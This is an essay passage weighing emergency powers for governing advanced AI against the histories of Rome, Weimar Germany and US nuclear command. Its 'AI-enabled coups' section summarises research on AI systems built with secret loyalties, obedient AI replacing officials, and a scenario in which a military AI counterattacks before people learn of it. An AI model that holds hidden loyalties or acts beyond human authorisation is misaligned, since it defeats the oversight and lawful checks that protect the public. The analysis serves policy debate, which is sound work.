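In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold. This rate comes from developers being able to run a model of a given ability about ten times more cheaply each year, with about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. The growth matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But if AI systems one day do as much research as all humans, 100 units each, then a year later humans would contribute about 104 units and AI systems 2,500, a 13-fold increase in the total.

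On this basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. To show how this would affect decisions, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People and institutions do not speed up with the technology, so the effect is much as if everyone were awake for only 100 minutes a day.

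This supports the first three steps of the argument for emergency powers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not take the last two. They count extreme concentration of power among the main dangers and want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They write that merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also make it easier for a few people to take control.

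They advise preparing early, because limits on power are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will hold it. They also suggest agreeing now on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, for example the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. In an emergency law, a trigger like that would also prevent the official who gains the power from deciding when the emergency has begun.

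### A project run by the government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer to proposing concentration outright. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, the core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He did not expect the government to own the companies, and thought their relationship might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing.

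Aschenbrenner thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that in an intelligence explosion officials would have to make decisions more like those in a war. He imagines that safety tests give ambiguous results and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A public comment period seems unlikely to help with that decision.

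He also argued that somebody will control this technology regardless, and that a government with courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders is safer than an unelected chief executive. This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to private companies. But it relies on the checks within government, and a project meant to avoid delay will be under pressure to drop some of them.

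Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", and he was not confident that the government would be competent. He expected Congress to be involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also thought that the government would keep military uses while companies would be free to develop civilian ones "once the initial peril has passed", though he did not say who would decide that it had.

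Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists his warning that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the failure to protect them would soon be irreversible. The 24 months ended in June 2026 with the leading American companies still in private hands. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's predictions with specific dates more convincing about computing and energy than about politics. An emergency measure in 2024 would have relied heavily on the political predictions.

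Others have since taken up the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined what such a project would need, from secure data centres to a chain of command. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 drew public attention to a question that had mostly interested specialists. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

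Both of these 2026 proposals concern who should own AI. A legislature could settle that at its usual pace, so neither proposal depends on Congress being too slow. Adam Thierer opposes central control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and argues that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands for control.

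### How fast AI changed in 2026

Results on a 2026 test support the claim about speed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

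The other test measures hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to defeat a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released within the year, had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The conditions favoured the attackers, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

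| Change | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 rises from under 1% to 100% (adapted setup) | March to November 2026 | 8 |
| AI defeats the UK institute's small network, then its hardest | April to December 2026 | 8 |
| The EU proposes and adopts its postponement of the high-risk rules | November 2025 to June 2026 | 7 |
| California moves from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | September 2024 to September 2025 | 12 |
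| The EU proposes and adopts the AI Act | April 2021 to May 2024 | 37 |

AI capabilities can change greatly within months, and legislatures are usually slower. The EU kept pace only when it was amending an existing law against a deadline. But a legislature needs to move that fast only if it writes each new capability into statute. It can instead set a general duty and let an agency adjust the details, as the EU did when it allowed the Commission to change the computing threshold for the most powerful models.

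The tests also do not measure how soon harm follows. A model that can take over an undefended network in December may do great damage in January, or companies may first use the same model to repair their networks. The case for acting without the legislature is strongest when a danger is new, no agency has the power to deal with it, and it could do permanent damage within weeks. Most AI policy, including rules on hiring software and decisions about which state laws to displace, does not deal with dangers of this kind.

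### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act

People who want the government to take over advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, but its early years are a poor example of an executive acting quickly. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939, and the government set up a committee on uranium. As Aschenbrenner himself recounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and American officials ignored an important British report for much of 1941. The full-scale effort began only that December, more than two years after the letter, and no legislature caused the delay.

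Once the project was under way, the executive kept it from nearly all of Congress. The War Department hid the money in its budget and waited until 1944 to tell a handful of congressional leaders what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about one of the project's plants in 1943. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Nobody briefed Truman properly even after he became vice president in January 1945. He got a full account on 25 April, nearly two weeks after he became president and just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

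Wartime secrecy had an obvious purpose, but it later led Congress to break an agreement it didn't know existed. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec to pool their work on the bomb. Unaware of this, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that he would not have passed it in that form had he known. Aschenbrenner proposes the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies on AI. If that alliance were also kept secret from legislatures, they could easily break it by accident.

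The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is better evidence for slow lawmaking than for concentrating power. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. A House committee held one day of hearings on it, and added a second only after Manhattan Project scientists protested. Senator Brien McMahon then led a Senate inquiry that lasted months and wrote a different bill. The final Act created a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima.

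The wartime concentration of power was therefore partly reversed. The army handed its laboratories and factories to the civilian commission at the start of 1947, and in 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and that rule is still in force.

### One person's decision

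The president alone can still order the use of American nuclear weapons. This power began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. The 1946 Act gave custody of the weapons to the civilian commission and let only the president transfer them to the armed forces. No statute explicitly authorizes the president to launch them without asking anyone. Presidents rely on their role as commander in chief and on directives from the executive branch.

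Long-range missiles gave sole authority a new justification. A missile from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time or less. Once officers had detected and assessed an attack, the president would have only minutes to respond before the missiles hit, which was too little time for Congress to assemble. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to react to a blip on a radar screen.

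The procedure for ordering a US nuclear strike is short. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase of attack options. The president picks one and reads out a code that proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order to the crews. He does not need the consent of the defence secretary or anyone else. An officer may refuse an illegal order, but crews train to carry out authentic ones within minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

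The president has sole authority both to answer a nuclear attack and to start a nuclear war. Short warning times explain why one person should be able to respond to an attack already under way, but not why that person should be able to launch a first strike, when there is usually time to consult. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill, first proposed in 2016, that would require a declaration of war before a first strike, but it has never passed. Defenders of the present system say that enemies and allies must believe the president can act at once. That is a real consideration, but it extends the case for sole authority well beyond the need to respond before missiles land. The power has also outlasted the Cold War, and the president can veto any bill to limit it.

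The need to act quickly has also pushed launch authority down the chain of command, since someone else must be able to respond if the first missiles kill the president. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, officers several ranks below the president had authority to launch. A system that lets a few people act quickly also gives that ability to whoever replaces them. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

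### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Officers compared the warning with the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. After about six minutes they concluded it was a false alarm. Software that simulated an attack for training had got into the live system.

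The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

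Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody can be sure he prevented a war. But in both cases people used the few minutes they had to look for a second source of evidence, whose errors were independent of the first source's. Hamilton's argument for repeated examination requires the same independence. Independent evidence may be harder to find in an AI emergency, because the evidence that a model is dangerous might come only from the company that made it or the agency that wants power over it.

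Even a small group of decision-makers can need more time than a crisis seems to allow. In October 1962 Kennedy made the decision faster by bypassing Congress, but he and his advisers still debated in secret for almost a week before announcing their response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of them favoured air strikes at first, but they settled on a naval blockade. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's later view that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

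The comparison between AI and the bomb also has limits. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. If it is a single system that can complete any task on command, governments will fight to keep everyone else away from it. If it is more like "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products, they can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry. AI development may also be hard to seize because it relies on tacit knowledge in people's heads, which jhallard stresses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Officials have rehearsed the single decision to launch nuclear weapons for decades, whereas AI would require many decisions, most of them unfamiliar and few of them due within minutes.

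### AI-enabled coups

Emergency powers over AI may be more dangerous than other emergency powers because AI itself could help someone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's help, which has long been an obstacle to seizing power. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

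Lawyers who study the American executive have the same worry. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to refuse an illegal order. An AI system would not fear prosecution or have a crisis of conscience, and its designers could make it completely obedient. A government that replaces people with obedient machines also loses the kind of doubt Petrov had about his equipment.

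In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that past emergencies were limited because wars and crises ended, but rivals with AI could pose a threat that never ends. In one of his scenarios, a foreign power attacks the electricity grid or the banks, and the president orders AI monitoring of all network traffic. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays. He expects little resistance from courts, which have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies. He also argues that all of this would be possible with today's AI tools or those of the next few years.

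Another of his hypothetical scenarios challenges the idea that concentrating power keeps a responsible person in charge. At 3:47 in the morning, a foreign AI probes the grid. An American military AI detects it, chooses a counterattack under rules that officials approved earlier, and disables parts of the foreign country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51 and the president at 7:30. The reasoning is hard to fault. If Congress is too slow for decisions made at machine speed, so is the president. People can influence such decisions only by setting the rules beforehand, and there is usually time to debate those rules.

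Aschenbrenner has a partial answer to the danger of a coup. If private companies develop superintelligence, he writes, a chief executive might overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. This is a good reason to supervise the companies, but it doesn't show that one office should control them all, especially since a president who took exclusive control would already command an army. Several companies could instead compete under laws that a legislature wrote and courts enforce, with none having exclusive access to the best systems.

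The danger of a coup also affects the probability that emergency powers are reversed. Rulers who refused to give up such powers have always needed people to keep obeying them. If an emergency measure gives its holder AI systems that can do those people's work, it makes its own reversal less likely. The historical record predates such systems, so it could make reversal look more likely than it is.

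### Fast inventions and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny that there is an emergency of this kind. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and treat inventing better methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate steps. Hospitals, banks and government offices take years to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They also oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved parties, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against hacking.

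If they are right, legislatures have time. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 does not refute them, because it shows a gain in what models can do, not in what people use them for. The hacking results are more of a problem, because a hospital may take five years to adopt a new system, but a criminal with access to a capable model has no procurement rules to follow. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Whether they or the attackers gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may change from year to year. So the average speed of adoption is a good guide to policy on jobs or education, but for policy on cyberattacks, the speed of the fastest malicious user matters more.

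### Making legislatures faster

AI might also reduce the delay itself, mainly where it comes from a shortage of staff or expertise rather than from political disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start using AI tools that check arguments, forecast events and advise on policy. They complained in 2025 that civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. Legislatures could begin with routine work, using software to sort comments on draft rules, compare amendments (the European Parliament received thousands on the AI Act) and look for conflicts with existing law. But software would not have settled which committees should lead work on the AI Act, and it cannot supply the votes for the FRONTIER Act.

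A more ambitious idea is to let AI systems represent the public. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) imagines a company whose AI wins permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond. The paper suggests that AI representatives, guided by a record of what people value, could negotiate for the public at the same speed. It points to a method in which a chatbot first asks people what considerations lie behind their opinions. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation, and their judgements form a "moral graph" that software uses to identify the values the group considers wisest. In a trial on how ChatGPT should answer a girl who asks for advice, 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

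That result is encouraging, but it comes from one conversation. A dispute over a power station involves money and land as well as values, and the losers may be less generous. Edelman and colleagues leave open how such representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight. Another problem is that if the House, the Senate and the president all take advice from the same model, a flaw in it can mislead all three at once. Using different models for different institutions would help, unless their makers trained them in much the same way.

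O'Keefe would use expertise to strengthen Congress's veto. Under his proposal, the executive could not use an advanced AI system for the most dangerous government functions, such as criminal investigations or domestic military operations, until Congress had approved that system by statute. The president would submit a description of the system, its safeguards and its test results. O'Keefe argues that judging a specific system is much easier than writing rules in advance for every possible one. A new office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, would help members of Congress judge each system.

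If a gridlocked Congress approved no AI systems, the executive would have to go without them, so delay would limit the president's power instead of giving him a reason to act alone. Delay would also hold back useful systems, so O'Keefe would allow testing and most narrow AI tools in advance. He does not expect a new office to "wake Congress from its current slumber", but he thinks automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous.

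## Emergency rule in the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany

The argument for concentrating AI decisions depends on its last premise, that whoever receives the power will give it up. People who doubt this often cite Weimar Germany, where emergency decrees prepared the way for Hitler, while those who believe it can cite the Roman Republic, where for about three centuries dictators gave up their nearly absolute power. Both histories are more complicated than these summaries.

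### A dictator with one task

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally governed Rome, and each could block the other. When a danger seemed too much for them, one consul could name a dictator without the other's consent, usually after the Senate had suggested someone. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but only for a stated task. Many dictators led an army. Others held elections while the consuls were away, or drove a ritual nail into a temple wall to ward off plague.

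*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) describes the Roman dictatorship as expiring automatically after six months. Some historians doubt that this was a strict rule, but custom required a dictator to resign as soon as he had finished his task, and most did. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an enemy army and resigned after sixteen days. The historian Livy recorded this more than four centuries later, so the details may be legend.

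Other institutions kept running. The consuls stayed in office but took orders from the dictator, who could not draw money from the treasury without the Senate's permission. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, could probably still veto his actions inside the city. He also needed permission to ride a horse. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius, who had been appointed dictator to drive in the ritual nail, began raising troops for a war instead. His opponents forced him to resign, and he faced prosecution the following year.

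The system worked partly because a dictator had little to gain by staying in office. His soldiers were citizens with farms to return to, the wars were close to Rome, and his rivals were still in office. The long record of resignations is also less impressive because some dictators were appointed only to hold an election and had little power to give up. Even those appointed to fight wars were often standing in for a busy consul, since dictators won only five of the roughly 75 triumphs, the parades that honoured major victories, between 363 and 264 BC.

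### Sulla and Caesar

Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. A dictator's short term did not suit wars that were now far away and lasted for years, so the Senate extended the commands of ordinary generals instead. Soldiers came to depend on these generals for pay and land.

Sulla, one of these generals, won a civil war and revived the dictatorship in 82 BC. An assembly passed a law that made him dictator "to write laws and reconstitute the state", without the usual nomination by a consul. The law set no end date and gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, rewrote the constitution, and gave up the office within about three years. His resignation did not restore the old safeguards, because ambitious generals now knew that an army could take Rome and have its commander made dictator.

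Caesar removed the limit in stages. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days, long enough to hold the elections that made him consul. He took the office again in 48, received it for ten years in 46, and early in 44 became dictator for life. Senators killed him a few weeks later. Mark Antony then had the dictatorship abolished, but this did not restore the republic. When senators begged Augustus to become dictator in 22 BC, he refused because he already had enough power without it.

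### Article 48, clause by clause

Germany's first democratic constitution took effect in August 1919. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and a president, who appointed the chancellor. A second chamber, the Reichsrat, represented the state governments. The drafters wanted a president who could act when parliament was too slow, and they gave him Article 48. The text, most of which appears in English in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, had five paragraphs:

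1. If a state failed to carry out its legal duties, the president could use the army to make it do so.
2. If public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered", he could take the measures necessary to restore them. He could also temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.
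3. He had to inform the Reichstag without delay, and it could annul the measures.
4. A state government could take similar provisional measures in its own territory if delay was dangerous.
5. A later statute was to settle the details. The Reichstag never passed one.

The president decided for himself whether order was in danger. The chancellor or another minister had to countersign each decree, but the president could dismiss any of them. The Reichstag could cancel a decree by simple majority, but Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new members had another 30 days to meet, so he could govern without parliament for up to three months. Decrees did not expire, so they stayed in force unless a majority voted to cancel them.

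### How emergency powers helped the republic in 1923

The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used these powers often. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, a study of Hitler's Enabling Act, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923. He also counts six enabling acts, laws by which the Reichstag lent the cabinet some of its power to legislate. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, Ebert used the article 63 times in 1923 and 1924.

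In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and by November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Communists were preparing an uprising, and Hitler attempted a coup in Munich. On 13 October the Reichstag authorized Gustav Stresemann's cabinet to take whatever financial, economic and social measures it considered urgent. Two days later the cabinet founded the bank that issued a new currency, and the inflation soon ended.

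The limits on these powers worked. The October act was to lapse if the cabinet's party composition changed, and it lapsed within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the coalition. The next cabinet had to ask the Reichstag for a new act, which passed on 8 December and expired in February 1924. Ebert had given General Hans von Seeckt executive power over the whole country on the night of Hitler's coup, and Seeckt returned it at the end of February 1924.

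Stibbe (2024) argues in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* that the centrist parties saw temporary dictatorship, on terms set by parliament, as a way to protect democracy. They had learned this during the First World War, when the Reichstag let the Bundesrat, a council of the state governments, make economic law by decree. The Bundesrat issued about 250 decrees by the end of 1915. Reichstag members rarely tried to cancel them, and some complained that even this smaller body was far too slow to issue decrees on food supplies.

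Emergency rule succeeded in 1923, but it had drawbacks. Ebert sent troops against elected left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia, but not against the right-wing government of Bavaria, which was also defying Berlin. Some measures also outlasted the emergency powers used to enact them. To save money, the cabinet replaced traditional juries in January 1924 with mixed panels of judges and laypeople, which Germany still uses.

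### Government by decree, 1930 to 1932

Ebert died in 1925, and voters replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal with little attachment to the republic. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to balance the budget. Brüning made little effort to compromise, and Hindenburg put the plan into force by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag used its power under Article 48 to annul the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Brüning immediately read out an order dissolving the Reichstag. Hindenburg issued a new version of the decree eight days later, when there was no parliament to annul it.

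The September election increased the Nazis' seats from 12 to 107. In December, motions to annul another set of economic decrees failed in the Reichstag by 292 votes to 254, according to the index to its official record, the Reichstagsprotokolle. The Reichstag still had the power to cancel decrees, but the Social Democrats voted to keep these, despite disliking them, because they feared that bringing Brüning down would help the Nazis.

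| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 42 to 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

*Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider 1953) gives the same figures for statutes but counts 42 decrees for 1931, while other counts give 44. The subjects of the decrees also changed. Ebert had already used Article 48 against currency speculation in 1922, but Brüning used it for ordinary budgets. *The Economic State of Emergency* (Scheuerman 2000) finds the same change in many democracies between the wars, as governments began to treat a depression like an invasion. Scheuerman thinks a divided and paralysed legislature opened the way for executive rule in Germany. But a supportive Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt sweeping economic powers in 1933, so paralysis is not the only cause.

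The first paragraph of Article 48, which dealt with states that neglected their duties, did as much damage as the second. On 20 July 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to remove the elected government of Prussia, which contained about three fifths of Germany's population. JUSTICE, a legal magazine, calls the removal an unprecedented attack. The Prussian ministers went to court instead of resisting by force. Three months later the court let Papen keep control of the administration but let the old government keep its votes in the Reichsrat. A new decree took away those votes in February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor.

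### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

On 27 February 1933, six days before an election, somebody set fire to the Reichstag building. Hitler's government blamed a communist conspiracy, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice". The police could then arrest opponents without charge. The decree also let the national government take over any state that failed to keep order. Within weeks Hitler had used this clause to put commissioners in charge of the states he did not yet control, which gave him control of the Reichsrat too. Nobody ever revoked the decree, and Morsey calls it the real constitution of the Third Reich.

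Hitler also wanted to make laws without Hindenburg's signature. According to Schneider, officials began by copying the enabling act of December 1923 almost word for word. That act had helped to save the republic, which made it a respectable model for the republic's enemies. The cabinet then went much further, with a bill that let the government pass full statutes, including ones that departed from the constitution.

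The Reichstag debated the bill on 23 March, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building. Hitler promised to use the powers only for vital measures and said there would be few such cases. The Catholic Centre Party had asked him to promise in writing to restore civil liberties. Brüning, a former chancellor from the party, later recalled that Hitler agreed but never delivered the letter. Schneider estimates that the second reading took three minutes and the third took one minute. The bill passed by 444 to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, boasted that the Reichstag had done in one day what usually took years or decades.

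The police had kept all 81 communist members away, many of them in jail. But the 444 votes in favor were 68.6 percent of all 647 seats, so the bill would have reached two thirds even if every absent member had come and voted against it. A supermajority requirement is a weak safeguard when members are afraid or believe they can bargain with the person asking for power.

The Enabling Act contained several limits, and none of them held.

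| Limit in the Act | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Act lapses if another government replaces the present one | The leader of Hitler's coalition partner resigned in June 1933, but lawyers treated the government as unchanged because Hitler was still chancellor |
| The Reichstag remains as an institution | The government banned every party except the Nazis in July 1933 |
| The Reichsrat remains as an institution | The government abolished it in February 1934 |
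| The president keeps his rights | Hitler took over the office when Hindenburg died in August 1934 |
| The Act expires on 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943 |

Schneider compares the last extension to Baron Münchhausen's tale of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. By 1937 the expiry date no longer protected anyone, because nobody was left who could refuse to renew the Act.

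The legal form mattered because Hitler still needed judges and civil servants. Schneider agrees with Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official at the time, that most of them would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Act, they thought they had to obey.

### Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship

In 1921 the German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished between commissarial and sovereign dictators, a distinction that fits both histories. A commissarial dictator receives a commission from an existing authority, suspends parts of the constitution to protect it, and restores it afterwards. A sovereign dictator suspends the constitution to replace it, and claims to act for the people, who can make a new one. The early Roman dictators were commissarial, as were Stresemann's cabinet and General von Seeckt in 1923.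 Sulla's commission to "reconstitute the state" was sovereign. Hitler's power was commissarial in form, since the Reichstag had granted it for four years, but he used it to create a different state.

The distinction is easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Sulla presented himself as restoring the republic, and the Enabling Act was formally titled a law to relieve the distress of the people and the nation. A better early sign is whether the dictator can change the constitution. If he can only issue orders under it, the old order is still in place when he leaves. The Enabling Act failed this test as soon as it passed in 1933, because it let the cabinet enact laws that deviated from the constitution.

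Schmitt himself stretched the idea of commissarial dictatorship. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (De Wilde, 2010) describes a 1924 conference at which he and another jurist, Erwin Jacobi, argued that the president could set aside more of the constitution than the seven listed rights if this would save its "political substance". Most German jurists at the time read the list as a strict limit. The leading commentators also rejected Schmitt's more cautious theory that a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution but not destroy its basic structure, though West Germany adopted a rule of that kind in 1949. Schmitt advised the governments that ruled by decree, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

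### Rossiter's conditions

Rossiter (1948), in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, drew a more hopeful lesson from Rome. The book, a study of crisis government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, argues that ordinary democratic procedures are often unequal to a great crisis, and that a democracy therefore needs a temporary, stronger form of government. Rossiter, an American political scientist, set eleven conditions:

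1. The dictatorship is necessary to preserve the state and its constitution.
2. The people who will hold the power do not decide to create it.
3. The government makes specific provision for ending it at the start.
4. Every use of the power has a legal basis.
5. It changes no more rights or procedures than the crisis requires.
6. Its measures are not permanent.
7. It represents all groups that want to defend the constitution.
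8. Its holders remain answerable for everything they do.
9. They do not decide when it ends.
10. It does not outlast the crisis.
11. Afterwards the country returns as fully as possible to its earlier state.

The enabling acts of 1923 met most of these conditions, though abolishing the juries violated the sixth. Brüning's decrees failed the second and third from the beginning, since the president and chancellor gave themselves the power and set no date for returning it. After July 1930 they also failed the ninth, because the two men could dissolve the Reichstag when it tried to end a decree. Brüning's cabinet did not fully meet the seventh, because it did not include the Social Democrats, the largest democratic party. Hitler's government violated nearly all of the conditions.

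Before an emergency law passes, anyone can check whether it has an end date and whether someone other than the person using the power decides when it starts and stops. These tests are more useful than asking whether a measure is necessary or a crisis has ended, because those questions are matters of judgement, and the person with the power will usually be the one judging. A legislature could apply the same two tests to a proposed emergency power for AI.

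William Quirk, who wrote an introduction to Rossiter's book in 2002, calls the power to dissolve the Reichstag the drafters' "fatal mistake". France's constitution of 1958 forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while he is using emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt found such explicit bans in only 15 percent of constitutional emergency provisions in 2017.

### Whether Article 48 destroyed the republic

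Quirk himself adds that German democracy failed, and that a drafting error was not the cause. There is a good case for this. More than six million Germans were unemployed in January 1933. In the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists won 319 of the 608 seats. Both parties wanted to abolish the republic, and between them they could block every law, but they would never govern together. No rule about decrees could have produced a democratic majority in that Reichstag. Hindenburg did not need Article 48 to make Hitler chancellor, because he could appoint whomever he liked.

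This explains 1932 better than it explains 1930. When Brüning first ruled by decree, the Nazis had 12 seats and the next regular election was almost two years away. The clash over Article 48 brought the election forward while the depression was getting worse. Brüning then cut wages and public spending by decree, which probably added to unemployment, although economists still disagree about whether he had a realistic alternative. Perhaps no majority was possible even in 1930, but without the decrees he would have had to find one or resign.

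Article 48 also gave Hitler advantages. Papen had already used it to remove the Prussian government, so the national government controlled the Prussian police when Hitler took office. The Fire Decree, issued under the same article, let him arrest opponents before the election and the vote on the Enabling Act. A Nazi government might have seized these powers without Article 48, but it would have had to break the law openly, and Brecht thought officials would have resisted that.

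Article 48 did not make the collapse inevitable. The same text was in force in 1923, when the crisis was at least as frightening, and the republic recovered. The main differences in 1923 were that Ebert wanted the republic to survive and that the Reichstag could still form majorities to set terms for emergency rule. The probability that an emergency power will be reversed therefore depends on who holds it when the crisis ends, as well as on the law that created it.

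This changes the option-value calculation. With the earlier invented figures, waiting is better than acting if the delay does less harm than 45 − 39r, where r is the reversal probability. If a trustworthy leader would return an emergency power nine times in ten, the threshold is 9.9, and even a moderately harmful delay justifies acting at once. But if there is an even chance that the power will have passed to a successor who would return it only one time in ten, r falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 25.5. The Reichstag reduced this danger in October 1923 by making the powers it gave Stresemann's cabinet lapse if the coalition changed, whereas the Article 48 powers passed unchanged from Ebert to Hindenburg.

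## National emergencies in the United States since 1976

The US Constitution has no equivalent of Article 48 and gives the president no express emergency powers. Most of the president's emergency powers come from statutes that Congress passed in advance. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets rules for starting and ending the use of many of these powers. Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under it by June 2026, which is enough cases to show how often supposedly temporary powers end.

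### Forty years of forgotten emergencies

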